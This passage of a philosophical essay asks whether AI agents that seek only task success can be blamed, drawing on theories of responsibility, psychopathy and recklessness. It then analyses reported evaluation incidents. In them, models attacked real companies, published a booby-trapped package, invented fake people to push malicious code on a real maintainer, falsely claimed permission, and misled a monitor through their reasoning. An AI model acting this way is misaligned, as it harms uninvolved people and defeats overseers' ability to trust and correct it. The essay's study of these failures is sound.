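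The argument works only if its second premise means that the system *cannot* respond to anything except success. A greedy landlord may respond only to rent, yet we blame him because he could have responded to his tenant's illness. Showing that a system cannot respond to anything else is harder than showing that it does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two reasons for making blame depend on moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. First, blame harms the person blamed, and it seems unfair to harm someone this way if they could not reasonably have been expected to do better. Second, a being that cannot understand a norm cannot flout it, so its behaviour may lack the disrespect that blame responds to.

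### A being that does not care what moves it

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described what he called a wanton, a creature that has desires but no view about which of them it should act on. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates the addiction and wants to resist the craving. The other, a wanton, may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them leads to action. Frankfurt counted very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons. The wanton addict can still be clever, and may reason at length about how to get the drug.

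An agent that only seeks success seems to be a wanton, because it plans carefully without asking whether its goal is worth having. But it could stop being a wanton without becoming any more moral. For example, it might come to want to keep wanting success, only because agents that lose interest finish fewer tasks. It would then have a view about its own desires but still take no account of anyone else's interests.

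The philosopher Susan Wolf's character JoJo is a human example. The son of an evil dictator, he grows up to be the same kind of ruler, imprisoning and torturing his subjects. He is glad to have his desires, so he is not a wanton. Wolf argued that it may nevertheless be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Many readers will find it hard to excuse a torturer for this reason. Real psychopaths raise the same difficulty.

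### Whether psychopaths deserve blame

The psychopath in this debate is a somewhat idealised figure, a generally rational person who cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, sets out three positions. Gary Watson held that psychopaths are cruel, but that it makes no sense to hold them to moral demands because they are incapable of the mutual recognition such demands presuppose. Dana Nelkin denies that they are even cruel, because she thinks cruelty requires some understanding of what one is disregarding. Talbert thinks psychopaths can deserve blame, including resentment. Neil Levy is closer to Nelkin, and argues that someone who cannot comprehend a moral norm may fail to show respect without showing disrespect.

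Watson invented a creature called Psychlops to show how limited a capacity for judgement might be. The only practical judgements Psychlops can make are that a thing's flavour is a reason to eat it and that an action is worth doing if it leads to something tasty. If it kills a man for food, its behaviour implies that his death doesn't matter, but Watson thought it too simple to be malicious. The agent in the amorality argument is nearly the same, except that it judges actions by whether they lead to a completed task.

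Watson thought human psychopaths were different because they live among other people as colleagues and relatives, and can oppose something precisely because it is in another person's interest. Nelkin doubts that this sophistication adds any ill will if other people's interests never count as reasons for the psychopath.

Talbert replies by comparing two people who knowingly injure you because it will help them get what they want. Neither considers whether this is justified, but one could have recognised that it was wrong, while the other is a psychopath who could not. Talbert sees no good ground for resenting only one of them, because both foresaw the injury and acted for the same reason, and the first person's ability to recognise the wrong played no part in what happened.

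Talbert's comparison weakens one defence of the competence requirement, which is a problem for Nelkin. If blame requires someone to understand a moral claim and reject it, an unused ability to understand is not enough. Only people who saw that they were doing wrong could be blamed, and many ordinary, thoughtless wrongdoers would escape serious blame. The comparison does not weaken the other defence, the argument from fairness. It was reasonable to expect the competent person to notice the injury's moral importance, whether or not she did, but not reasonable to expect this of the psychopath.

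Even if Talbert is right about psychopaths, his conclusion may not extend to a pure success-seeker. His argument relies on what psychopaths share with ordinary people, including a general habit of weighing reasons and the ability to endorse the pain they cause. A success-seeker might plan as well as any human, and so resemble a psychopath in intelligence, but its concerns resemble those of Psychlops. It values only success, and the employees' loss of privacy is neither attractive nor unattractive to it.

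Real psychopaths can also talk easily about morality. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong describes a test of whether they mean it. Researchers gave prisoners a rapid word task in which a word such as "murder" should automatically trigger a negative response. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed this response. In those high in psychopathy it was much smaller or absent, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. The responses took less than a second, which made them hard to fake.

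Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and connects this with insanity defences that depend on whether the defendant could appreciate that an act was wrong, not just know that it was prohibited. The result is good evidence that the prisoners' moral reactions differ, but weaker evidence about their understanding, since someone might work out slowly what others feel at once. Semler's argument that moral understanding may not need feeling applies here too.

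### Three kinds of responsibility

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "blame", which covers several responses. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that people use three conceptions of responsibility, and later developed the theory in a book. Talbert explains what each conception requires in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2016), a review of that book.

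Attributability concerns character. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects what they care about or are committed to, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgement. An answerable person can say why they did one thing instead of another, so they must be able to see the considerations that favoured the alternative as reasons. The fitting responses include approval and disapproval, and the person can regret the choice. Accountability concerns regard for other people, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger. Shoemaker thinks anger demands that the offender take up the victim's point of view, so it is apt only towards someone who could do that, either by feeling what the victim feels or by coming to see the victim's concerns as possible reasons.

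On Shoemaker's account, someone can be responsible in one of these three ways without being responsible in the others. Psychopaths deserve disdain for their cruelty, but not the disapproval or anger that would be fitting towards someone who could see the reasons against it. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be a poor target for criticism of her moral judgement but still be fully able to feel what she has done to somebody, so she can be accountable without being answerable.

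In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) recognises only one kind of responsibility, answerability. On this view, a person is responsible for something if it makes sense, in principle, to ask her to justify it. It makes sense to ask a woman to justify her contempt for a neighbour, even if she never consciously decided to feel it, but not to ask her to justify her height. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others.

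Talbert raises a different objection, that people are often angry with those they have no hope of reaching, such as the dead or committed torturers who will never listen. So at least some moral anger does not depend on successful communication, and that kind might be fitting towards a psychopath.

If Shoemaker is right, the premise that blame requires moral competence is true of anger that demands acknowledgement but not of disdain for a bad character. The amorality argument could then show at most that a success-seeker is neither answerable nor accountable for ignoring moral reasons.

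*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) draws on current theories of responsibility to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. Attributability, the kind of responsibility that disdain responds to, looks like the easiest kind for a machine to have, but it requires a character, and a character requires caring about something. If the office agent's goal is only a pattern in what it does, disdain for the agent is hard to tell apart from giving it a low grade.

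### Animals with moral emotions

In experiments published in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most went hungry rather than pull it. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that animals can act for moral reasons in cases like this, because emotions such as compassion can move them. He calls such an animal a moral subject but not a moral agent, because it cannot ask whether its motives are good and so is not responsible for what it does.

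In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) says that some animals pursue goals, but nobody holds them responsible because they cannot judge what is permissible and act on that judgement.

If Rowlands is right, some animals respond to moral reasons and still do not deserve blame. Blame may still require responsiveness to moral reasons, but responsiveness is not enough. An office agent that left the folder closed out of something like concern for the employees might likewise be a moral subject, yet not be blameworthy if it later opened one. It would also be an odd sort of moral subject, because language models can discuss almost any moral reason but may not be moved by it, while the monkeys were apparently moved by something they could not discuss.

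### A company that wants only profit

Companies pose a bigger problem for the amorality argument because people often blame them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, purely self-interested agent better than any human does. If such a firm can deserve blame, perhaps a success-seeking AI agent can too.

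The sinking of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987 killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company operating it had been sloppy at every level, but nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List points out that this mismatch does not show that the company itself was responsible, since there may simply be less responsibility than we would like, as there is after an earthquake. One also has to show that the company is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

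List gives three conditions for this, building on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, and treats them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Moral agency:** it acts intentionally, can make normative judgements about its choices, and can be guided by them.
- **Relevant information:** it has the information it needs to assess its choices normatively, or reasonable access to it.
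- **Free choice:** it has the freedom and control that the choice requires.

Suppose a toymaker learns that a part of its best-selling doll comes loose and can choke a child. It compares the cost of a recall with the likely cost of lawsuits and keeps selling. The company responded only to profit, but its directors understood why a choking child matters and could have put the issue to a vote. The company had the ability to be guided by a moral judgement and did not use it. We can therefore blame the toymaker and still hold that blame requires moral competence. If the company's constitution prevented anything except profit from affecting a decision, it would fail List's first condition, and the blame would belong to whoever set it up that way or went along with it.

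The office agent does reasonably well on information, since its prompt contained the access rule and it knew that the folder held salaries. An agent that had lost track of its instructions late in a long run might fail here. The office agent also acts intentionally in List's undemanding sense, which requires only that an agent has states that represent the world and states that set goals, and that it pursues those goals in light of how it represents the world. It can produce normative judgements on request, but it is much less certain that those judgements can guide what it does.

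Whether the agent chose freely is disputed. It had an alternative, since it could have reported the closed folder. But *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility needs, because they are engineered. Wolf's treatment of JoJo suggests a reply. JoJo's upbringing excuses him only because of what it left him unable to understand, and someone with the same upbringing who did understand would have no such excuse. By the same reasoning, the engineering of an agent should matter only through the abilities it gave the agent or left out. This reply does not answer those who think that design is a form of manipulation whatever abilities it produces.

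Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that companies are the wrong model for AI agents. One important difference is that a company can draw on the moral understanding of the people in it, while an AI agent working alone has only its own. List still thinks AI systems might qualify as responsible under certain conditions, and the three conditions don't rule this out.

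The table applies Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to these cases. Shoemaker gives the verdict on psychopaths and doubts whether animals and very young children have characters in the relevant sense. The remaining entries come from applying the same tests.

| Case | Attributable? | Answerable? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath | Yes, for cruelty | No, except in a weak sense | No, for lack of empathy |
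| Animal or very young child | Probably not | No, cannot compare reasons for and against | No, cannot understand the demand |
| Adult wanton | Doubtful, since it has desires but no commitments | No, never judges which desire to act on | Possibly, if capable of empathy |
| Profit-seeking company | Yes, through its lasting policies | Yes, if its procedures can take in reasons besides profit | Yes, if it can treat its victims' concerns as reasons |
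| Pure success-seeker | Only if it cares about its goal | No, can compare only routes to success | No |

### Whether trained agents respond only to success

Training an agent for success may not produce the pure success-seeker supposed so far, although the amorality argument assumes it does. An agent can respond to things that its reward does not depend on. A salesman paid only on commission may still refuse to sell a tall ladder to a frail customer, because he brought other concerns to the job. Similarly, a language model begins reinforcement learning having already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people ought to treat each other. Rewarding success may weaken whatever it learned there, but does not automatically erase it.

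Models make moral judgements that resemble people's. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked people and 19 model configurations whether a patient was responsible for harmful behaviour. On a five-point scale, people averaged 4.42 and the models 4.43. Agreement was weaker on more morally loaded questions, such as whether the patient was responsible for the disease. Models that reason before answering still matched people closely on these questions, but the others attributed noticeably less responsibility.

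An agent that lacked all moral concepts would be unlikely to do this well, but the model gives up nothing by judging a patient in a questionnaire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to use morally relevant information from strong moral competence, which includes motivation and concern for others. It holds that current models lack this strong competence, and notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. Keshet similarly denies that moral reasoning in a model's output shows that reasons guided the output. The psychopaths Sinnott-Armstrong discusses are a good reason to take this warning seriously.

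What agents do is better evidence than what they say. The best agents in Gray Swan's tests passed up nearly every opportunity to cheat, and Anthropic's model made no unauthorised attacks in the simulations before it was trained in hackable environments. Either result is hard to explain if the agents responded only to success, unless they expected to be caught. So the second premise is probably false of many real agents, though a learned prohibition might be holding them back rather than a moral reason. Experiments on when models stop can help to distinguish these two explanations.

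The pure success-seeker is better understood as an idealisation, like the economist's perfectly selfish consumer, and some agents come closer to it than others. Anthropic's model came fairly close after the training that rewarded cheating.

### Blind, unmoved or too easily outweighed

Chai and Railton write that feedback will make agents safer only if the agents can recognise and evaluate harm to others and also give it weight in their decisions. An agent may therefore ignore a moral reason because it doesn't recognise the harm, misjudges it, or gives it too little weight.

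The formula for weighing costs, $V(a) - wH(a)$, distinguishes three kinds of agent. An agent without moral concepts has no $H$, so it cannot represent the exposure of forty salaries as a harm to anyone. An agent that has the concepts but is unmoved by them can estimate $H$ correctly, but its $w$ is zero. A third agent is moved too weakly, with a $w$ above zero but smaller than it should be.

Suppose that delivering the spreadsheet is worth 10, reporting the closed folder is worth 0, and the harm of exposing the salaries is 30. For the weakly moved agent, with a $w$ of 0.2, the harm counts for 6, so it uses the login because 10 minus 6 is more than 0. The other two agents also use the login. If delivery is worth only 5, the weakly moved agent reports the closed folder, while the other two still use the login. Asking those two what is wrong with exposing people's salaries would help to tell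 them apart, since only one of them knows. The experiment would have to leave out the access rule to be a test of moral reasons, because an agent with a mild aversion to breaking rules would behave like the weakly moved agent.

The amorality argument works best for the agent without moral concepts, which is in the position of Psychlops. It is much less convincing for the agent that understands moral reasons but is not moved by them. Not being moved by a reason one fully understands seems too easy an excuse. Nelkin excuses psychopaths because they cannot grasp moral facts, but she regards grasping them and not caring as a real vice. An agent that *could* not be moved might seem to have a better defence, though not on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They hold that a mechanism which can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other, and this agent reacts to reasons that bear on success.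 Mele's example of the man too afraid to leave his house suggests that they are wrong, in which case the defence may succeed.

The amorality argument does not apply to the weakly moved agent, because it recognises the harm and sometimes acts on that recognition, as ordinary selfish people do. It might still escape blame on other grounds, for instance because it cannot keep a commitment from one run to the next.

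## Whether pressing on despite signs of harm is recklessness

An agent that can see harm coming and presses on seems reckless. Anthropic applied that word to its own models in September 2026, after several had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation. Some kept believing this, or at least kept writing it, through many hours of evidence against it. Whether this was recklessness in the ordinary sense depends on what the models were aware of, which is hard to establish even in a person.

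### States of mind in the law

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, ranks wrongdoing by state of mind. Section 2.02 lists purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person is reckless about a harm if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. They are negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act in the same situation.

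Suppose a demolition driver's boss tells him a house is empty, but he arrives to find washing on the line. If he thinks somebody may still live there and starts the machine anyway, he is reckless. If this never occurs to him, though it would have occurred to any careful driver, he is negligent. The two cases differ only in whether he is aware of the risk.

The word "unjustifiable" brings in the purpose of the act. An ambulance driver may take risks at a junction that nobody should take to get home for dinner. The Code gives no formula, but a simple sum shows how small a risk can still be too large. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody is in the house, $h$ the harm if so, and $b$ what the driver gains by starting now instead of knocking first. Starting is worth it only if

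$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the gain, he should knock as soon as the chance is above about 1%.

Wilful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid learning a fact. For example, a driver who is nearly sure someone is inside might stay away from the windows so he can later say he saw nobody. The Code treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes it doesn't exist. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Wilful blindness therefore requires more awareness than recklessness.

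None of this quite fits a driver who sees the washing and persuades himself that the last tenants left it behind. If he believes the house is empty when he starts the machine, he is not consciously disregarding a risk. By the Code's definitions he is at most negligent, unless we can judge him by his state of mind when he still had doubts.

### Ignorance of one's own making

Philosophers have studied in some detail whether blame for a harm can be traced back to an earlier failure. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger, but he would have known it if he had read the medical journal that reported it. Smith called the earlier failure a benighting act, because it left him in the dark. At the bedside he does what seems best to him, so if he is to blame for the baby's blindness, it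 must be because he didn't read the journal. It is not obvious that this is enough, since another doctor may have been just as lazy but never treated such a baby, and it seems odd for luck to make one of them so much worse than the other.

Gideon Rosen drew a far more sceptical conclusion in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and later work. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
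2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame.
3. If they did not know that the earlier act or omission was wrong, the same question arises about that.
4. So blame requires that, somewhere in the history, they did wrong while knowing that it was wrong.

Rosen thinks we can seldom be confident that anyone meets this condition. The driver who talked himself out of his doubt probably didn't know he was reasoning badly, and if he didn't, he isn't to blame either.

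William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be culpable for their ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong. They are to blame if we could reasonably have expected them to do better, given their abilities and opportunities, and they failed through a vice such as laziness, arrogance or dogmatism. On this view the driver is to blame, because he had the ability and time to find out but settled for the convenient answer. The dispute matters for AI agents because Anthropic found behavior in its models that looks much like the driver's self-persuasion.

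### What the models knew and chose

Anthropic assessed four incidents, all from exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, a model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. The model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access, and nothing in the prompt limited where it could look. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

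Claude Mythos 5 chose to publish a booby-trapped program in PyPI, a public software library, expecting the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the program, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. The model used credentials from one of these systems to get into that firm's live database.

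Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the data in its assigned target and came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

The test system shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

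An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times, then looked elsewhere and broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic was understandably less worried about this case than about the others, since the model had tried to stop safely and the test had prevented it.

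### How Anthropic changed its mind

The company had been more lenient at first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were part of the simulation. Anthropic did criticise the lengths to which Mythos 5 went, because it thought a human participant would have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. It also took some comfort that the research model had stopped of its own accord.

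By August 31 the emphasis had shifted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed operational security and two faults in the models, which it called motivated reasoning and recklessness. It said the misleading set-up had also contributed. In its September assessment, Anthropic went further, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

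The September text defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task "even when this could lead to harm". This definition describes behaviour and doesn't mention awareness, so it would cover the demolition driver even if he had no way of knowing about the tenant. A model can be reckless in this sense without consciously disregarding anything, so the company's use of the word is no evidence that the legal definition applies. The company's other term, biased reasoning, means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that favour justifying one's actions. Unlike recklessness, this term concerns the reasoning between the evidence and the act, and most of the experiments were about it.

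### Changing the evidence

Unlike investigators questioning a suspect, researchers can return a model to an earlier point in the run, change what it has just seen, and let it continue many times. They can also stop it there, ask it a question, and then discard that copy.

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the system was real. Fresh copies of the model examined each tool result from the incident in isolation and judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real in the rest.

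The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model. The fresh copies saw each result without the rest of the run, while the model in the run had read that it had no internet access. That gave it good reason to expect a simulation, so it should have needed more evidence to conclude otherwise. Even so, the 79% shows that the model could recognise the signs, so it is reasonable to hold it to a standard that requires recognising them. Negligence requires that ability, but recklessness requires actual awareness, which the ability does not prove.

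Evidence of awareness comes from the answers given when Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the program, about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the program, more than a thousand actions later. It fell even though the evidence that real systems might be affected had not weakened.

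At action 81 the model also remarked, unprompted, that the site's defences looked like those of the real internet. At action 82 it wrote that publishing to the real library would be a real attack and not acceptable, then said it was fairly confident that this one was simulated. When researchers stopped a copy at about this point and asked how likely it was that the target was real, it answered 5%. They asked why it was going ahead in that case, and it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

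The model should not have changed its estimate in that reply, because a question about its reasons is not evidence about the internet. Even the lower figure may be too high to justify continuing under the calculation used for the demolition driver, since the benefit of solving an exercise is tiny compared with the harm of attacking strangers. Across many such conversations, the model withdrew its admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read (27% against 13%).

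Anthropic then strengthened the signs that the target was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, this raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. In one run, it noted that the site looked either real or like a very complete simulation and continued "regardless".

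This is close to a test of whether an agent responds to moral reasons, because the task stayed the same and only the likelihood of hurting real people changed. The result suggests that Mythos 5 registered the reason but did not act on it. But when Anthropic added a line stating plainly that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never followed the original plan, though in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated way to carry it out.

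A reminder about scope also worked, but less well with each turn the model took after it. When the prompt ended with a message limiting the task to the systems named in that message, the model stopped in 90% of runs. It stopped in 55% of runs if it had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. After three turns the reminder was still in the prompt, word for word, followed only by the model's own activity.

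### Assumed permission and a way out

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that its target was a real website with real users, and when asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But it claimed to have permission 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it had none.

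The model acted against the site in about two thirds of runs, with or without stronger signs that the company was real, as one would expect if it already knew this. A notice on the site forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, nearly all of it reading pages, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. The model's conduct seems to have depended on whether it thought it was allowed, but in repeats of the key moments, its reasoning questioned the permission in only 1.5% of cases.

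In a person, this would be closer to negligence than to recklessness. A removal man who empties the wrong flat because the name on the bell is nearly right has failed to check something anyone in his job should check, but he hasn't ignored a risk he knew about. Opus 4.7 also seems a better candidate than Mythos 5 for responding to reasons, because it changed course when it encountered the reason relevant to its error. An office agent that used a colleague's login because it assumed the company wouldn't mind would be in much the same position, except that a written rule would have prohibited what it did.

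The research model worked harder to establish the facts than either of the others but still got them wrong. It reasoned at length about whether the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this reasoning pointed to a real system, while the model itself had judged that 31% did. When asked afterwards, it always admitted some bias, which Mythos 5 was much less likely to do.

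The model's decision to stop, which the July report had described as encouraging, turned out to be partly luck. When Anthropic repeated the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when a fictitious company name replaced the real one, and it always did so when Anthropic added a sentence to its reasoning saying that the target was real. The moral reason could therefore stop the model, but usually only after someone else had concluded for it that the target was real.

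Anthropic also gave this model new instructions that said it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid justification. The model ended the task within four turns in every run from the point where its target disappeared. It did so within ten turns in 40% of runs from the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real.

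This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model would do anything to succeed. It looked determined partly because it recognised no other way to finish. The lower figure also matters, because it shows that the same offer worked less well once the model had begun to argue for continuing. Offering an exit seems to help most before an agent has found another route.

### A test with the internet left open

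The false statement about internet access could explain much of this. A security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests that excuse, because the testers had left the internet open on purpose. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that those 17 actions occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

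In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to the maintainer of a small software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and that in August the Institute could not yet tell when the agent had understood it was acting in the real world.

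In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the long run, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked copies of it about the situation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still carried on in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 runs and carried on in 3.

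Six of the seven models in the main comparison often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would suffer. This gap between what they said and what they did depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them, all from Anthropic.

In 90% of its answers about why it thought the maintainer was simulated, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, and they are no more likely to appear in a fake project than in a real one, so the file is not evidence either way. Sometimes the model argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider. This treats the best reason for stopping as a reason to continue, much as a person might reason that the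 wallet in his hand must be his own because he would never steal.

The best grounds for calling Mythos 5's reasoning biased come from Järviniemi and colleagues, who catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in it. All 15 favoured the conclusion that its situation was simulated, whereas if the model were just a poor reasoner, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Less capable models from the same company also made fewer of these mistakes.

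The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. This is how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, with the main reason that its chain of thought gave when it held back:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
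| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. The low figures for Anthropic's newest models are also hard to interpret, because those models often suspected an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

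### How far to trust a model's own account

Anthropic's July report relied mainly on the chain of thought, which can be incomplete, as Anthropic now warns. The chain of thought can also mislead a reader who takes it at face value. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions because the model's talk of a simulation had misled it. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them.

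Follow-up questions to an interrupted copy of the model may produce the thoughts they seem to reveal. 88% of copies acknowledged a possible effect on real systems, but the question had just suggested the idea to them. The model raised the possibility far less often during the run, when nobody asked.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 19% of the actions that Mythos 5 explicitly described as simulated, the translation contained a sign that the system was real. If accurate, these translations would be the closest evidence of concealed doubt, but such tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. The resampling experiments are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the model's honesty, although they only show what changes its behaviour and cannot establish what it was aware of. METR has agreed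 to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, and UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### Error, disregard or momentum

The most charitable explanation is honest error. The prompt was wrong, security exercises often contain realistic detail, and Anthropic points out that much of its training takes place in simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming that they are in one. A strong expectation of this kind can be perfectly rational. What matters is how it responds to evidence. If $S$ stands for "simulated", $R$ for "real" and $E$ for a new piece of evidence, the odds should change like this:

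$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and the model then met five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet. The odds would fall to 99 to 243, a chance of about 71% that the internet was real. Mythos 5 met hundreds of such signs. They were not independent, so the calculation exaggerates their effect, but the model's confidence that it was in a simulation should have fallen during the run, and it rose instead. Honest error explains how the mistake began, but it does much less to explain why it lasted. In the UK AISI case, no false statement started the mistake.

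Conscious disregard fits a short part of the run better than the whole. Around action 82, Mythos 5 wrote down what it would be doing if the internet were real, called that unacceptable, and went on without resolving the doubt. If a person had written this in a diary, most juries would probably call what followed reckless. By the time of publication, the model no longer acknowledged the risk even when asked, so any blame for publishing would have to depend on the earlier moment, as with Smith's doctor. Rosen would ask whether the model knew then that it was reasoning badly, and Anthropic found no evidence that it did. FitzPatrick would ask whether it had the ability and the opportunity to do better. It had both, and in many hours it never ran a systematic test of whether the internet was real.

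The remaining possibility is that the model had no belief to be honest or dishonest about. On this account, training has left it with a tendency to continue whatever it has been doing, and its sentences about simulations are just the kind of text that accompanies continuing. The best evidence for this is the fading reminder and a detail from the long run. The software twice replaced the model's history with a summary, and after the second replacement the model's acknowledgement of possible harm rose from almost nothing to about 40%. A summary should have had less effect if the model had held a settled belief.

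Momentum would also explain why evidence had so little effect once the plan was under way. Morton and Paul allow a committed person to require more evidence of failure than an onlooker would, but not to raise that standard whenever the evidence meets it. A system that just carries on would seem to keep raising its standard, even if it had no standard for evidence.

But momentum alone can't explain what made the models stop. The research model backed off only when the company's name was real. Opus 4.7 continued despite evidence that the company was real, but stopped when it saw evidence that it lacked permission. A mere tendency to continue would not depend so much on the content of the interruption. These differences are much easier to describe by saying that the research model took its target to be a replica and Opus 4.7 took itself to have permission, which is Dennett's reason for using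 such words.

Some philosophers would go beyond usefulness. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is denying that a model has a competence because it gets its results in an unhuman way. They also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a model lacks a competence because it performed poorly, when something else may have interfered. They are writing about cognitive ability, but both points bear on belief. The fact that a model's states arise from training and token probabilities does not rule out that they are beliefs. And the contrast between 79% and 1% suggests that the long run obstructed a competence the model had. Neither point proves that Mythos 5 believed anything, and a belief that changes with the last few turns would be a thin one by human standards.

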